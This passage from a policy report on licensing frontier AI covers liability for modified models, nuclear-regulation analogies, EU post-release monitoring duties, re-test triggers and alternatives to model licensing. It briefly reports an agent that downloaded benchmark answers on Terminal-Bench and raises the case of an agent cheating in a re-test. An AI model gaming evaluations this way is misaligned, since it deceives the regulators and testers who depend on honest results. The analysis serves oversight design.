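Several American proposals would change who pays. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have made original developers responsible for most modified versions of their models. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules. The Act would also make a company that uses someone else's AI system liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, a rule similar to the EU's.

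Senator Cynthia Lummis's June 2025 RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, but only if the developers publish certain information about their models. The duty of care that three senators were negotiating in September 2026 could also affect lawsuits. If Congress required developers to design against catastrophe, victims might cite a breach as evidence of negligence, unless the final text ruled this out.

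Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) borrows more directly from nuclear law. It proposes making the developers of the most advanced models exclusively liable for the worst AI accidents, without proof of fault but up to a limit, and requiring them to carry insurance. This would compensate victims quickly and give insurers a reason to inspect developers. But as with any exclusive liability rule, others would have little reason to take care, including those who modify the models. Kierans and colleagues suggest that limits on liability could encourage developers to accept federal certification and document their safety work, but warn that such limits would not reduce the damage itself.

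### One loss under different rules

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and sells a hacking agent built on it. A customer whom the police never find uses the agent to shut down a chain of hospitals, causing $2 billion in losses. The original developer has $10 billion in assets, and the modifier has $100 million. A court assigns 30 percent of the fault to the developer, for skipping a standard fine-tuning test, and 70 percent to the modifier.

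Under the insurance rule in the table, the law limits the total payout to $1.5 billion. The developer's insurer pays the first $500 million, then the developer and 19 other licensed developers pay $50 million each. We assume that nobody has insurance under the other rules. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer | Modifier | Insurer and other developers | Victims or taxpayers |
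|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays everything | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Modifier alone is liable | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Each pays only for its own fault | 600 | 100 | 0 | 1,300 |
| Shared liability with recourse | 1,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap with compulsory insurance | 50 | 0 | 1,450 | 500 |
| Foreseeable enhancements only, and this one was foreseeable | 1,900 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreseeable enhancements only, and this one was not | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |

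With recourse, the developer pays the victims $2 billion and then claims the modifier's 70 percent, or $1.4 billion. It recovers only $100 million because the modifier has nothing more. The victims are fully compensated, but the developer is left paying $1.9 billion, more than three times its share. It therefore has a strong reason to find out who uses its models and how much insurance they carry. If the law required the modifier to carry $500 million of insurance, the developer's bill would fall to $1.4 billion.

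Under the cap, the developer pays only $50 million and the victims still recover three-quarters of their loss. But with only twenty developers in the pool, each would have to promise $750 million to match the $15 billion that reactor owners would provide. Careful developers would also object to paying for careless ones, although having to pay would give them a reason to press for higher standards across the industry. A fixed cap would need regular review, because the possible damage grows with the model's capability.

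If developers pay only for harm from foreseeable enhancements, who pays depends on whether the court finds the enhancement foreseeable. A licensing law could reduce this uncertainty by defining as foreseeable any technique that was public on the day of approval. The developer would then be liable for everything in E(t₀), and so for the whole elicitation gap. For a hosted model, the definition could also include techniques that become public while the developer still offers the model, as the EU's directive in effect does. For an open-weight model, the modifier would pay for harm from later enhancements, and a fund financed by all licensed developers would pay when the modifier could not.

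Shared liability with recourse seems the best starting point, with compulsory insurance for developers and for companies that sell major modifications. It gives both a reason to take care, and victims can receive money without first working out who was at fault. Developers could limit their exposure as nuclear operators do when they ship material. A modifier with its own certificate and enough insurance could accept liability for its version in a written contract, and the original developer would remain liable until then.

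Such a scheme should copy a safeguard in the Paris Convention, which lets an operator accept liability for a shipment of nuclear material only if it has a direct economic interest in that material. The rule prevents companies from choosing an operator merely because its country sets a low limit on liability. Without a similar rule for AI, a developer could transfer its liability to a shell company with no assets beyond a certificate and a minimal insurance policy.

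## Re-testing, monitoring and reopening an approval

Liability rules compensate people for harm after it has happened. A regulator can also act earlier if it learns that an approved model has become more dangerous, by testing the model again and changing or cancelling the approval. US nuclear law has a procedure for hazards that increase without the licensee doing anything, but after the Fukushima accident it took almost ten years to complete at one plant. An AI regulator would have to finish in weeks, and it would have little power over already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

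### Earthquakes and floods after Fukushima

A reactor's licence limits its power, but estimates of the earthquakes it may face can change after the licence is issued. Companies applying to build new reactors in the United States supplied newer models of earthquakes in the centre and east of the country, which led NRC staff to realise that the hazard at some existing plants was higher than they had thought. They opened a study in 2005 and concluded in 2010 that there was no immediate safety concern.

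In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi nuclear plant in Japan. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent every power reactor licensee a letter, *Request for Information Pursuant to Title 10* (2012), under section 50.54(f) of its regulations. Licensees had to answer under oath, and the NRC would use their answers to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke their licences. They first recalculated their earthquake and flood hazards with the methods then in use for new reactors, and some also had to estimate the risk of an accident. The NRC then decided whether to require changes.

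The NRC expected the work to take an average of 13,300 hours per plant, or nearly seven person-years. It hoped to have enough information to decide on most plants within five years and on all within seven. A few plants never finished the work. The NRC's *Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status for Operating Reactors* (2021) records that the owner of Indian Point and Palisades got permission to postpone the rest until after both plants were due to close.

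### The backfit rule

Asking for information is easier than requiring a change. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* section, number 50.109, protects licensees from new demands after they have their licence. A backfit is a change to a plant, its design or its procedures that results from a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC may impose one only if its analysis shows two things:

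- the change would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety or of national security;
- this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant, including the cost of shutting it down to do the work.

The test does not apply if the change is needed to make the plant comply with its licence or existing rules, if it is needed to ensure "adequate protection" of the public, or if the NRC is redefining how much protection is adequate. If adequate protection requires a change, the NRC must order it whatever it costs, and may consider cost only when choosing between methods that would each be sufficient. In an emergency it can act first and write down its reasons later.

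After Fukushima, NRC staff drafted a rule that would have made every plant prepare its emergency equipment for the recalculated hazards. The agency's commissioners removed that requirement in January 2019 because it did not pass the cost-benefit test for backfits, as NRC (2019) explains in a staff discussion paper. Staff then had to decide plant by plant and ask the licensees of 21 sites whether they still intended to make the flood improvements they had described, because some had expected the rule to make these compulsory.

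### The outcome at H. B. Robinson

Duke Energy's H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina was designed for an earthquake with a peak acceleration of 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The new calculation gave 0.3 g. At that level, the turbine building had a 60 percent chance of failing after knocking against the building next to it. Its failure would cut off outside power and several of the pumps that cool the reactor.

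NRC's *H. B. Robinson Steam Electric Plant, Unit No. 2* (2020) puts the average estimate of the frequency of core damage from earthquakes at 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or about once in 7,700 years. That was 13 times the level at which staff look closely at a plant, but well below the level of about 10⁻³ that would support immediate action. As far as the staff knew, Duke had complied with its licence throughout.

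Duke compared the costs and decided not to strengthen the turbine building. It promised four cheaper changes that would give the reactor other supplies of cooling water, including a new well pump. Duke estimated that these would lower the frequency of core damage by 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. That is 60 percent of the central estimate of 9.3 × 10⁻⁵, but the remaining 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ is still above the NRC's screening level of 10⁻⁵. In September 2020 a panel of NRC managers accepted the promises and did not pursue a formal backfit. The last change was due by the end of 2021, nearly ten years after the original letter.

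The procedure made the plant safer, and the threat of a backfit probably helped. The procedure was slow partly because the geology and engineering were difficult, and partly because a large earthquake was unlikely in any given year. Neither reason would justify a similar delay for an AI model that thousands of people are trying to improve.

### Aircraft orders and drug labels

Aviation authorities can move much faster. Six days after the Bournemouth incident, European regulators ordered owners to switch off Tamarack's active winglets. An airworthiness directive applies to every aircraft with the unsafe design, so the authority doesn't have to prove that each owner did something wrong.

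Drug regulators have options between doing nothing and banning a drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration can require further trials after approval, collect reports of side effects, change a drug's label or remove it from the market. A new label can warn doctors about a danger while patients who benefit continue to take the drug.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this system would transfer easily to AI. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and regulators usually know which harms to look for, such as liver damage. Doctors, pharmacies and insurers also help enforce the rules. A warning label on an AI model might influence a hospital or a bank, but it would not stop a criminal and might even help one.

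### Monitoring duties under the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice already has rules for reopening a risk assessment. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025) sets out what signatories must do after they release a model with systemic risk. The code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

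Signatories must monitor their models' capabilities and effects after release. The code suggests methods such as bug bounties, public leaderboards, and watching software repositories, known malware and online forums. Signatories must also run quick tests at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, user access, available tools or the computing power used when the model runs. They must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. They can't normally delay publication of an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

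Before release, each signatory sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on why the model's risks are acceptable. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must then update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples in the code cover nearly every route by which capability grows:

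- further training, new tools or more computing at the time of use has materially changed what the model can do;
- people use the model differently or have built it into different systems;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- better evaluation methods have appeared, or the original tests no longer seem valid.

Everything in this list applies whether or not the signatory caused the change, so it could have to reassess its model because a third party wrote a powerful scaffold.

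The deadlines are much stricter for changes the company makes itself. It must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before it releases the change. For anything else, Samwald and colleagues allow "a reasonable amount of time" after the company becomes aware of the problem. The company must send the update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, but can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. Serious incidents have fixed deadlines, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property.

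A company must also update its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted one. The first exception is a weakness because it may tempt a company to skip testing with the latest scaffolds and budgets, which is the only way to know that capabilities haven't changed.

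If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The code therefore contains most of a reopening procedure, but it lets the company decide when to start it.

### What to watch

A licensing authority would need a baseline to compare new evidence with. *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021), written after the Fukushima reviews, records the best current estimate of the seismic hazard at each site so that NRC staff can judge new data against it. The NRC now assesses new data continuously, under a programme described in *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment*. For an AI model, the baseline would be the test tasks, scaffolds, token budgets and scores from the original approval.

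New public scaffolds are the easiest thing to check, because the authority can download one and run every approved model in it. With 20 approved models and ten promising new scaffolds a month, there would be 200 combinations to test each month. AISI paid about $10 per attempt for hacking attempts with 50 million tokens. At that price, 100 attempts per combination would cost $200,000 a month.

So many comparisons will produce false alarms. If each has a 5 percent chance of showing a gain that isn't there, about ten a month will do so. A stricter standard, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, would reduce this to about two a year. But for a model that solves 30 percent of tasks, two scores based on 100 independent attempts each would then have to differ by about

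3.1 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.20,

or 20 percentage points, before the authority took notice. With 400 attempts each, 10 points would be enough. The cheapest solution is to screen every combination with 100 attempts and repeat only the suspicious ones with 400. Ten repeats a month would add $40,000.

A new record on a public benchmark is a reason for the authority to run its own tests, but not to restrict a model. The record may come from a better scaffold, a larger budget or, as happened on Terminal-Bench, an agent that downloaded the answers.

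Misuse reports are the best evidence that a danger is real, but they will often arrive late. A company whose network has been attacked may never find out which model the attacker used, whereas a patient usually knows which drug they took. The provider of a hosted model can search its own records for the attack, but nobody has such records for an open-weight model.

There are too many derivative models to test each one. Testing most of those with their refusals removed would reveal little new, provided the original approval included a test of a version that didn't refuse. The authority could concentrate on popular derivatives, those whose makers advertise them as good at hacking or biology, and those that took a lot of computing to train.

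### Who does the watching

The licensee sees the most, at least for a hosted model, but it has a reason not to search thoroughly for new abilities, because each one it finds could mean losing money or its approval. It should have to report what only it can see, such as misuse of its service, unusual growth in customers' token use and the results of its own tests. The penalty for concealing a finding should be much larger than any loss from reporting it.

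A public laboratory should test the new scaffolds, because one scaffold may affect many models and it would be wasteful for each developer to test it separately. A central laboratory can also compare the results. AISI and CAISI already do similar work on a voluntary basis. Licence fees could pay for the testing. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the EU's chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under it, so the number of developers should be manageable.

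Independent researchers would find things that both had missed. The EU's rules on free access and publication are a good model for them, and it would help to reward the first person to report an important enhancement privately. An immediate public announcement would warn defenders, but criminals would also learn which scaffold to use.

### When a re-test is due

A trigger should be definite enough that neither side can argue for months about whether it has occurred. If the approval allowed for capability to grow by a factor of g, the authority could order a full re-test when screening suggests growth by a factor of √g, which is half the margin on a multiplicative scale. A model approved at a time horizon of 2 hours with a threefold margin would be re-tested when screening suggests that its time horizon has reached about 3.5 hours.

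The deadlines in this table are illustrative, but testers could probably meet them, since AISI ran its attack on Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra in four days.

| Signal | Trigger | Full re-test due within |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse report | credible evidence that the model did something the approval assumed it could not do | 7 days |
| New scaffold or tool | repeated screening shows growth of √g or more | 14 days |
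| Derivative model | a fine-tuned version shows growth of √g or more | 14 days |
| Benchmark jump | an outside score far above the baseline, with no sign of cheating | 30 days |
| Price cut | the tokens that a fixed sum can buy have doubled since approval | 30 days |

Regular re-tests can depend on how close the model is to the capability threshold. If capability grows by a factor of G each year, a model that tests at c will reach a threshold of θ in

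12 × ln(θ ÷ c) ÷ ln G months.

If the threshold is 10 hours and horizons grow sevenfold a year, a model with a 2-hour horizon would reach the threshold in 9.9 months, one at 5 hours in 4.3 months and one at 8 hours in 1.4 months. Re-testing after half the remaining time would mean waits of about five months, two months and three weeks. This concentrates testing on the models most likely to become dangerous, but it depends on a growth rate that nobody can forecast well.

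### Expiry dates and event triggers

An approval with a fixed expiry date ends unless the licensee shows that the model is still safe. With event triggers alone, the approval continues until somebody notices a problem and the authority acts. An expiry date therefore works even if monitoring fails, and it puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep selling. However, the date is not tied to when new techniques appear, and renewals take up testers' time even if nothing has changed.

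Combining the two works better than either alone. If important techniques appear at random and every model has a re-test every six months, the average technique will be in use for three months before the next one. Now add triggers that catch 70 percent of techniques within half a month. The average delay falls to

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25 months.

With triggers but no regular re-tests, the authority might never discover the other 30 percent.

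Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed longer licences in July 2026. Renewed operating licences could last 40 years instead of 20, and licences to manufacture reactors 40 instead of 15. According to the article, the NRC argues that longer manufacturing licences would be no less safe, because it could still impose new requirements if a problem emerged. It also points out that Congress chose the original 40-year limit on operating licences for antitrust and financial reasons, not for safety. These arguments are reasonable for reactors, whose owners monitor ageing parts and whose hazards change slowly, but they are poor arguments for long AI approvals.

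One part of the proposal would suit AI well. An early site permit, which settles most questions about a location before construction, would no longer expire. But the agency would treat time-sensitive information, such as earthquake data, as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated it. An AI approval could continue indefinitely, while its capability test results would expire after, say, six months. The developer would then have to submit new test results, but would not have to resubmit its security plans or descriptions of its training data.

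### Deciding what to do after a re-test

The backfit rule suggests how an authority could respond to the result of a re-test. If the model is still within its margin, the approval stands. If the model has used up its margin but remains below the threshold, the authority compares the costs and benefits of new conditions. If the model is over the threshold, the authority must act whatever the cost, and considers cost only when choosing between sufficient remedies.

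In the middle case, the authority might consider closing a model's fine-tuning service to customers whose identity the provider hasn't checked. If this would cost $30 million a year and lower the yearly chance of a $5 billion attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year and be worth doing. But nobody can calculate the chance of an AI-assisted attack the way Duke's engineers could calculate the chance that each building would fail in an earthquake of a given strength. If the authority had to prove its case with such figures, it would often lose. Once a model has used up the margin, it would be fairer to the public to make the licensee show that further conditions are unnecessary.

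### Restricting a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can make almost any change within hours, so it can choose a remedy that fits the cause of the capability growth. If a new tool made the model dangerous, the provider can remove the tool. It can limit token budgets if the danger comes from large ones, and if the danger comes from fine-tuning, it can close that service or screen training jobs more strictly. Filters can block some dangerous requests regardless of how the customer's scaffold works, but they will miss others and obstruct some legitimate work.

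When these measures are too weak, the provider can restrict the model to vetted users, as Samwald and colleagues suggest and as OpenAI planned for Astra's full hacking abilities. This keeps the model available to people who defend networks. Withdrawal is the last resort, and it can itself cause harm if hospitals or emergency services depend on the model. The licence should bind the developer and every cloud company that hosts the model, because otherwise a dangerous version could stay on sale elsewhere.

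### Conditions before an open-weight release

After an open release, the authority can order the developer to stop distributing the weights, ask download sites to remove them and forbid companies to sell access to the model. These measures would stop many casual users and most businesses, but not a determined attacker, who will already have a copy or get one from someone else.

The important conditions therefore have to apply before release. The authority can require worst-case fine-tuning tests, a larger safety margin and a period as a hosted model before the weights are released. The EU's code mentions initially holding back the weights as one possible safeguard. The authority could also require the developer to give software companies early access so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers do.

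Re-testing an open-weight model still has some value. If the authority finds that people can now use the model to break into a common type of network, it can warn the owners of those networks. If capabilities have grown more than expected, the authority also has a good reason to demand a larger margin for the model's successor.

### When a licensee loses an approval through others' acts

A developer could follow every rule and still lose its approval because someone else published a scaffold that made its model more capable. Its customers would lose a product they had built on, and its investors would lose money they had spent relying on the government's approval.

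The case for compensation is that the public benefits from a restriction and should share its cost. An authority that had to pay would also think harder before restricting a useful model, but the expense might deter it from restrictions that are needed. If a model earned its developer $100 million a month, three months' compensation would be $300 million, which could exceed the authority's whole budget. Compensation would also weaken the developer's incentive to leave a wide margin or to choose a release it could reverse.

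Notice periods are easier to justify. A hospital needs time to move to another model, and a developer needs time to challenge a faulty test. But the danger continues during the notice period, and announcing that a model will lose its hacking tools in 90 days gives criminals a reason to use them before then. The length of notice should depend on the result of the re-test. The authority could give 60 or 90 days' notice for a model below the threshold, but for one well above it, the authority should act at once and then hold a hearing within a few weeks. The backfit rule allows the same order of events in an emergency.

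The most convincing view is that developers should treat this risk as part of the business. Duke paid to protect Robinson from earthquakes it did not cause, and drug companies lose products to side effects that trials did not reveal. AI developers also profit from other people's enhancements, because a better scaffold makes a model more useful and sells more tokens. A developer that keeps this gain has a weak claim to compensation for the corresponding loss. It can also plan for the loss. If it has a 5 percent chance each year of losing a model that would have earned another $500 million, the expected cost is $25 million a year, which it can include in its prices or perhaps insure against.

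This argument assumes that the authority treats competitors alike. Otherwise, a company could pay for a scaffold designed to push a rival's model over the threshold. Testing every comparable approved model with the same scaffold would remove much of the advantage of doing this. The NRC set a precedent when it sent its 2012 letter to all reactor licensees at once. Compensation does seem fair when the authority restricts a model because of its own mistake, for example if the testers failed to notice that the agent had cheated in the re-test.

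## Licensing companies, systems or uses in place of models

Safety margins, certificates for modifiers and repeated tests are all ways to repair a licence that applies to a model. Some critics think the model is the wrong thing to license. If much of what an AI system can do comes from its scaffold and the computing it uses, a regulator who examines the model sees only one component. The law could apply instead to the company that develops the AI, to the finished system, to the way people use it, or to the computers it runs on.

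### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a US law on the most advanced AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. They begin with the weaknesses of compute thresholds like the one in California's vetoed SB 1047. Shortly after the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, but it almost certainly used too little training compute for the bill to cover it. A company could also run hundreds of these small models together as one system without any of them exceeding the threshold.

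A law could instead cover any model that shows a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this because a developer could then avoid being covered by not looking for such abilities, and for now the public depends on developers to find them.

They prefer a trigger based on spending. Their example covers any company that spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. By their count, only five to ten US firms produce such systems, and that group changes more slowly than the models do. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one.

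Some states already take company size into account. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California's SB 53 combines a revenue threshold of $500 million with a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that company thresholds may bring in large firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. This criticism is fair for revenue thresholds but weaker for thresholds that count only spending on AI.

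### Enhancements made inside the company

A company-based law could require anything from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these options, partly because they may disagree with each other. They mention intermediate measures such as a chief risk officer who reports to the board and independent auditors for the riskiest decisions.

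For enhancements, they suggest that a developer might have to report at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities in any model or system it was training, storing or using, and how it had tested for them. Between reports, it might also have to disclose any major decision likely to increase capability substantially, whether the company called this a new model, an update or a new scaffold.

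Suppose a developer builds a new scaffold for a two-year-old model, and the model's time horizon on hacking tasks rises from 2 hours to 6. A law based on training compute would require nothing, because the training compute has not changed, whereas a company-based law would require the developer to report the gain. Someone would still have to define and measure a "substantial" gain, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept. Reporting the gain also does not prevent anything unless the regulator can stop the change.

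The SAFE AI Act, one of the three leading bills in Congress, would go further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. It would also let CAISI require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. This somewhat resembles a reactor's power limit, although it would restrict only the developer's own work. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If time horizons doubled every five months, they would grow about twelvefold in that time (2^(18/5) ≈ 12).

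### An outsider with an open-weight model

A company-based law does little about capability growth that third parties cause. Suppose a start-up spends $2 million on a hacking scaffold for Kimi K3. That is 0.2 percent of the $1 billion trigger, so the start-up has no duties. The model's developer cannot report the scaffold because it does not know about it. A trigger of $2 million would cover the start-up and many harmless companies, but it would still miss a criminal who writes a scaffold in an afternoon.

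Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They contrast banks with drug makers, whose actions do not normally make a drug riskier once it has left the factory. Open-weight models fit neither comparison well, because they have left the developer's control, as a drug has, but other people can still make them more dangerous.

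The two authors admit that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the most advanced ones, and that they have no very good answer for this. A company-based law could still cover a developer's decision to publish a model's weights, but to judge that decision the regulator would have to predict what outsiders might do with the model, which is just as hard as under a model licence.

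### Licences for complete systems

The table compares company-based rules with four alternatives, by who holds the duty and which kinds of growth each covers:

| What the law covers | Who holds the duty | Growth it covers | Growth it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | large developers | the developer's own fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and token limits | what outsiders do with open weights |
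| Complete systems | whoever sells the system | tools, scaffolds and token budgets built into the product | private scaffolds and tools that customers add |
| Particular uses | the organisation using AI | growth by any route, if the user obeys the law | criminal use |
| Large-scale computing | cloud companies | large fine-tunes and very heavy use | cheap scaffolds, small fine-tunes and privately owned chips |
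| Companies under continuous supervision | large developers | the developer's own changes and growth visible in its customers' use | what outsiders do with open weights |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI to include systems as well as models. A regulator that licensed systems would test the model with the scaffold, tools and token budget that customers will get. In the earlier notation, the seller fixes e and b, so the test result should be close to what the product can do when it goes on sale.

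The campaign group ControlAI proposes an "application licence" for developers who build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic if the application brought no significant gain in capability. This would spare most businesses a review, but somebody has to find out whether there is a gain. Some developers will fail to declare one if the decision is left to them, and automatic approval saves the regulator no work if it has to test every application. The regulator could probably manage no more than random checks, with heavy penalties for false declarations.

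### Rules on particular uses

Rules on use can cover capability gains from any source, because they do not depend on who improved the model or how. For example, a law might require a power company to get permission before letting any AI agent control its network, and to renew that permission whenever the agent becomes more capable.

Such rules can easily become too broad. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could have applied to an employer that merely advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

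A narrower law could avoid this problem, but criminals would not apply for permission under any law, and breaking into networks is already illegal. Ordinary users would also struggle to detect a dangerous tendency that a model acquired in training. Rules on use therefore work much better for hospitals and power companies, which have reason to comply, than against deliberate attackers.

### Duties on cloud companies

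Cloud companies rent out many of the chips used to train and run models, so a law could make them report very large jobs. A US executive order from 2023, since revoked, required reports from companies that hosted large computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁰ operations per second, combined with network links above 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting a training run. SB 1047 would also have placed duties on computing providers, but SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

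Caputo suggests extending such rules from training to use. Regulators would count all the computing used to develop and run a model. Cloud companies would report any customer whose use of a model exceeded a threshold, set higher than the amount of computing used to train it, unless the customer was trusted or had permission.

A rough calculation suggests that this threshold would miss most attacks. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a hacking attempt with 50 million tokens takes about

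2 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10⁷ = 10¹⁹ operations.

If the model took 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer could make a million such attempts before using as much computing as the training did. At the roughly $10 AISI paid per attempt, that would cost about $10 million. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous use may not take enough computing to stand out, and that monitoring it would be more intrusive than monitoring training. Reporting would work better for large fine-tunes, since a cloud company could hardly overlook a job like Moonshot's further training of Kimi K3.

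Cloud companies could also check who their customers are. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and found that the basic technology for 15 of them is already in commercial use. None was adequate against a state that runs its own service. Controls that a provider applies from outside a model can survive fine-tuning, unlike those built into it. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also describe commercial services, so they offer little reassurance about models that people run on their own chips.

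### Continuous supervision

Wills explains in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level, examine new products before launch and demand changes when something worries them. They don't have to wait for an application or a scheduled test. Wills would apply this to AI by prohibiting certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer accepts supervision. This is in effect a licence for the company, though a compute threshold may still decide which companies need one.

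Supervisors could learn of growth sooner than a regulator that relies on periodic reports. If engineers discover in March that a new scaffold has doubled a model's time horizon, a supervisor who attends their meetings can find out that month, while a regulator that receives reports every six months might not hear until September. Bennett argues in an essay on this approach that periodic inspections and standardised reports are not enough for complex, fast-moving, high-stakes industries. Supervisors could also ask the provider of a hosted model how its customers' token use was changing. They could not see what people do with downloaded weights, but they could delay a release.

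The main drawback is the supervisors' wide discretion. Wills warns that they may make arbitrary decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, or become too deferential to an industry that pays much better than the government. Their access to company secrets would also make them a target for hackers. A regulator could limit arbitrary decisions and uncertainty about compliance by publishing the test results behind any restriction, with the dangerous details removed.

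### Strengthening defences before capabilities spread

None of these arrangements would stop someone from building a private scaffold around a downloaded model. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. If dangerous capabilities become widespread, they recommend massive investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

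Regulators can help by controlling who gets access first. Wills suggests that supervisors could arrange releases so that institutions critical to safety have time to adapt. The US government has already used its influence to delay general access. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that Axios reported approval for a broad launch on 8 July 2026. OpenAI had announced one of the GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, so the partners' head start seems to have been about 12 days. That is probably enough time to find some flaws in important software, but not to install the fixes everywhere.

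Defenders have more time before an equally capable open-weight model appears. In AISI's July comparison, the best open-weight model was four to seven months behind hosted models in hacking. If an organisation repairs 10 percent of its remaining vulnerable machines each month, 53 percent are still vulnerable after six months (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If it repairs 30 percent a month, 12 percent are (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). A government that cannot delay the open-weight model may still be able to pay for faster repairs. However, an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine, and a more capable model may find flaws that the defenders did not know about.

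### Why supporters still favour approving models

Supporters of model approval can accept much of this criticism and still argue that oversight costs least at the companies that train the models. By testing a base model once, regulators learn something about every system that people later build on it. Suppose a full assessment costs $2 million. If ten developers each release four models a year, testing them all costs $80 million. Testing one system from each of the 18,000 organisations that were building on OpenAI's models through Microsoft at the end of 2023 would cost $36 billion.

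Training compute also has practical advantages as a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that developers can estimate it before training and that the companies operating the chips may be able to verify it, but advises against using it alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the threshold is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few systems. It adds that governments could give the newest chips only to developers that accept oversight. LawAI, a legal research group, considers a compute threshold the best trigger available despite its flaws, but warns that without regular updates a law may soon cover the wrong systems. Even Ansari, who argues that rules on training are not enough, would keep the threshold as a first screen.

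This case depends on training remaining expensive and concentrated. According to Caputo, that could change if larger training runs stopped bringing large gains. The leading companies would then need fewer chips, chips would become cheaper, and many more companies could reach the same level. A regulator that relied on knowing the few leading firms would lose track of the field. Caputo suggests that it could instead follow the main techniques, which will probably be fewer than the companies, and offer small developers free evaluations and a safety accreditation that would attract customers.

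By late 2026 this had happened only in part. More companies were publishing strong open-weight models, but training the largest ones still took a great many chips. While that remains true, company-based rules and model approval would apply to largely the same firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed law, in which training one sufficiently large model would subject all of a developer's risky activities to regulation. Such a law could require the developer to report its own enhancements throughout the year and to get approval before publishing any weights.
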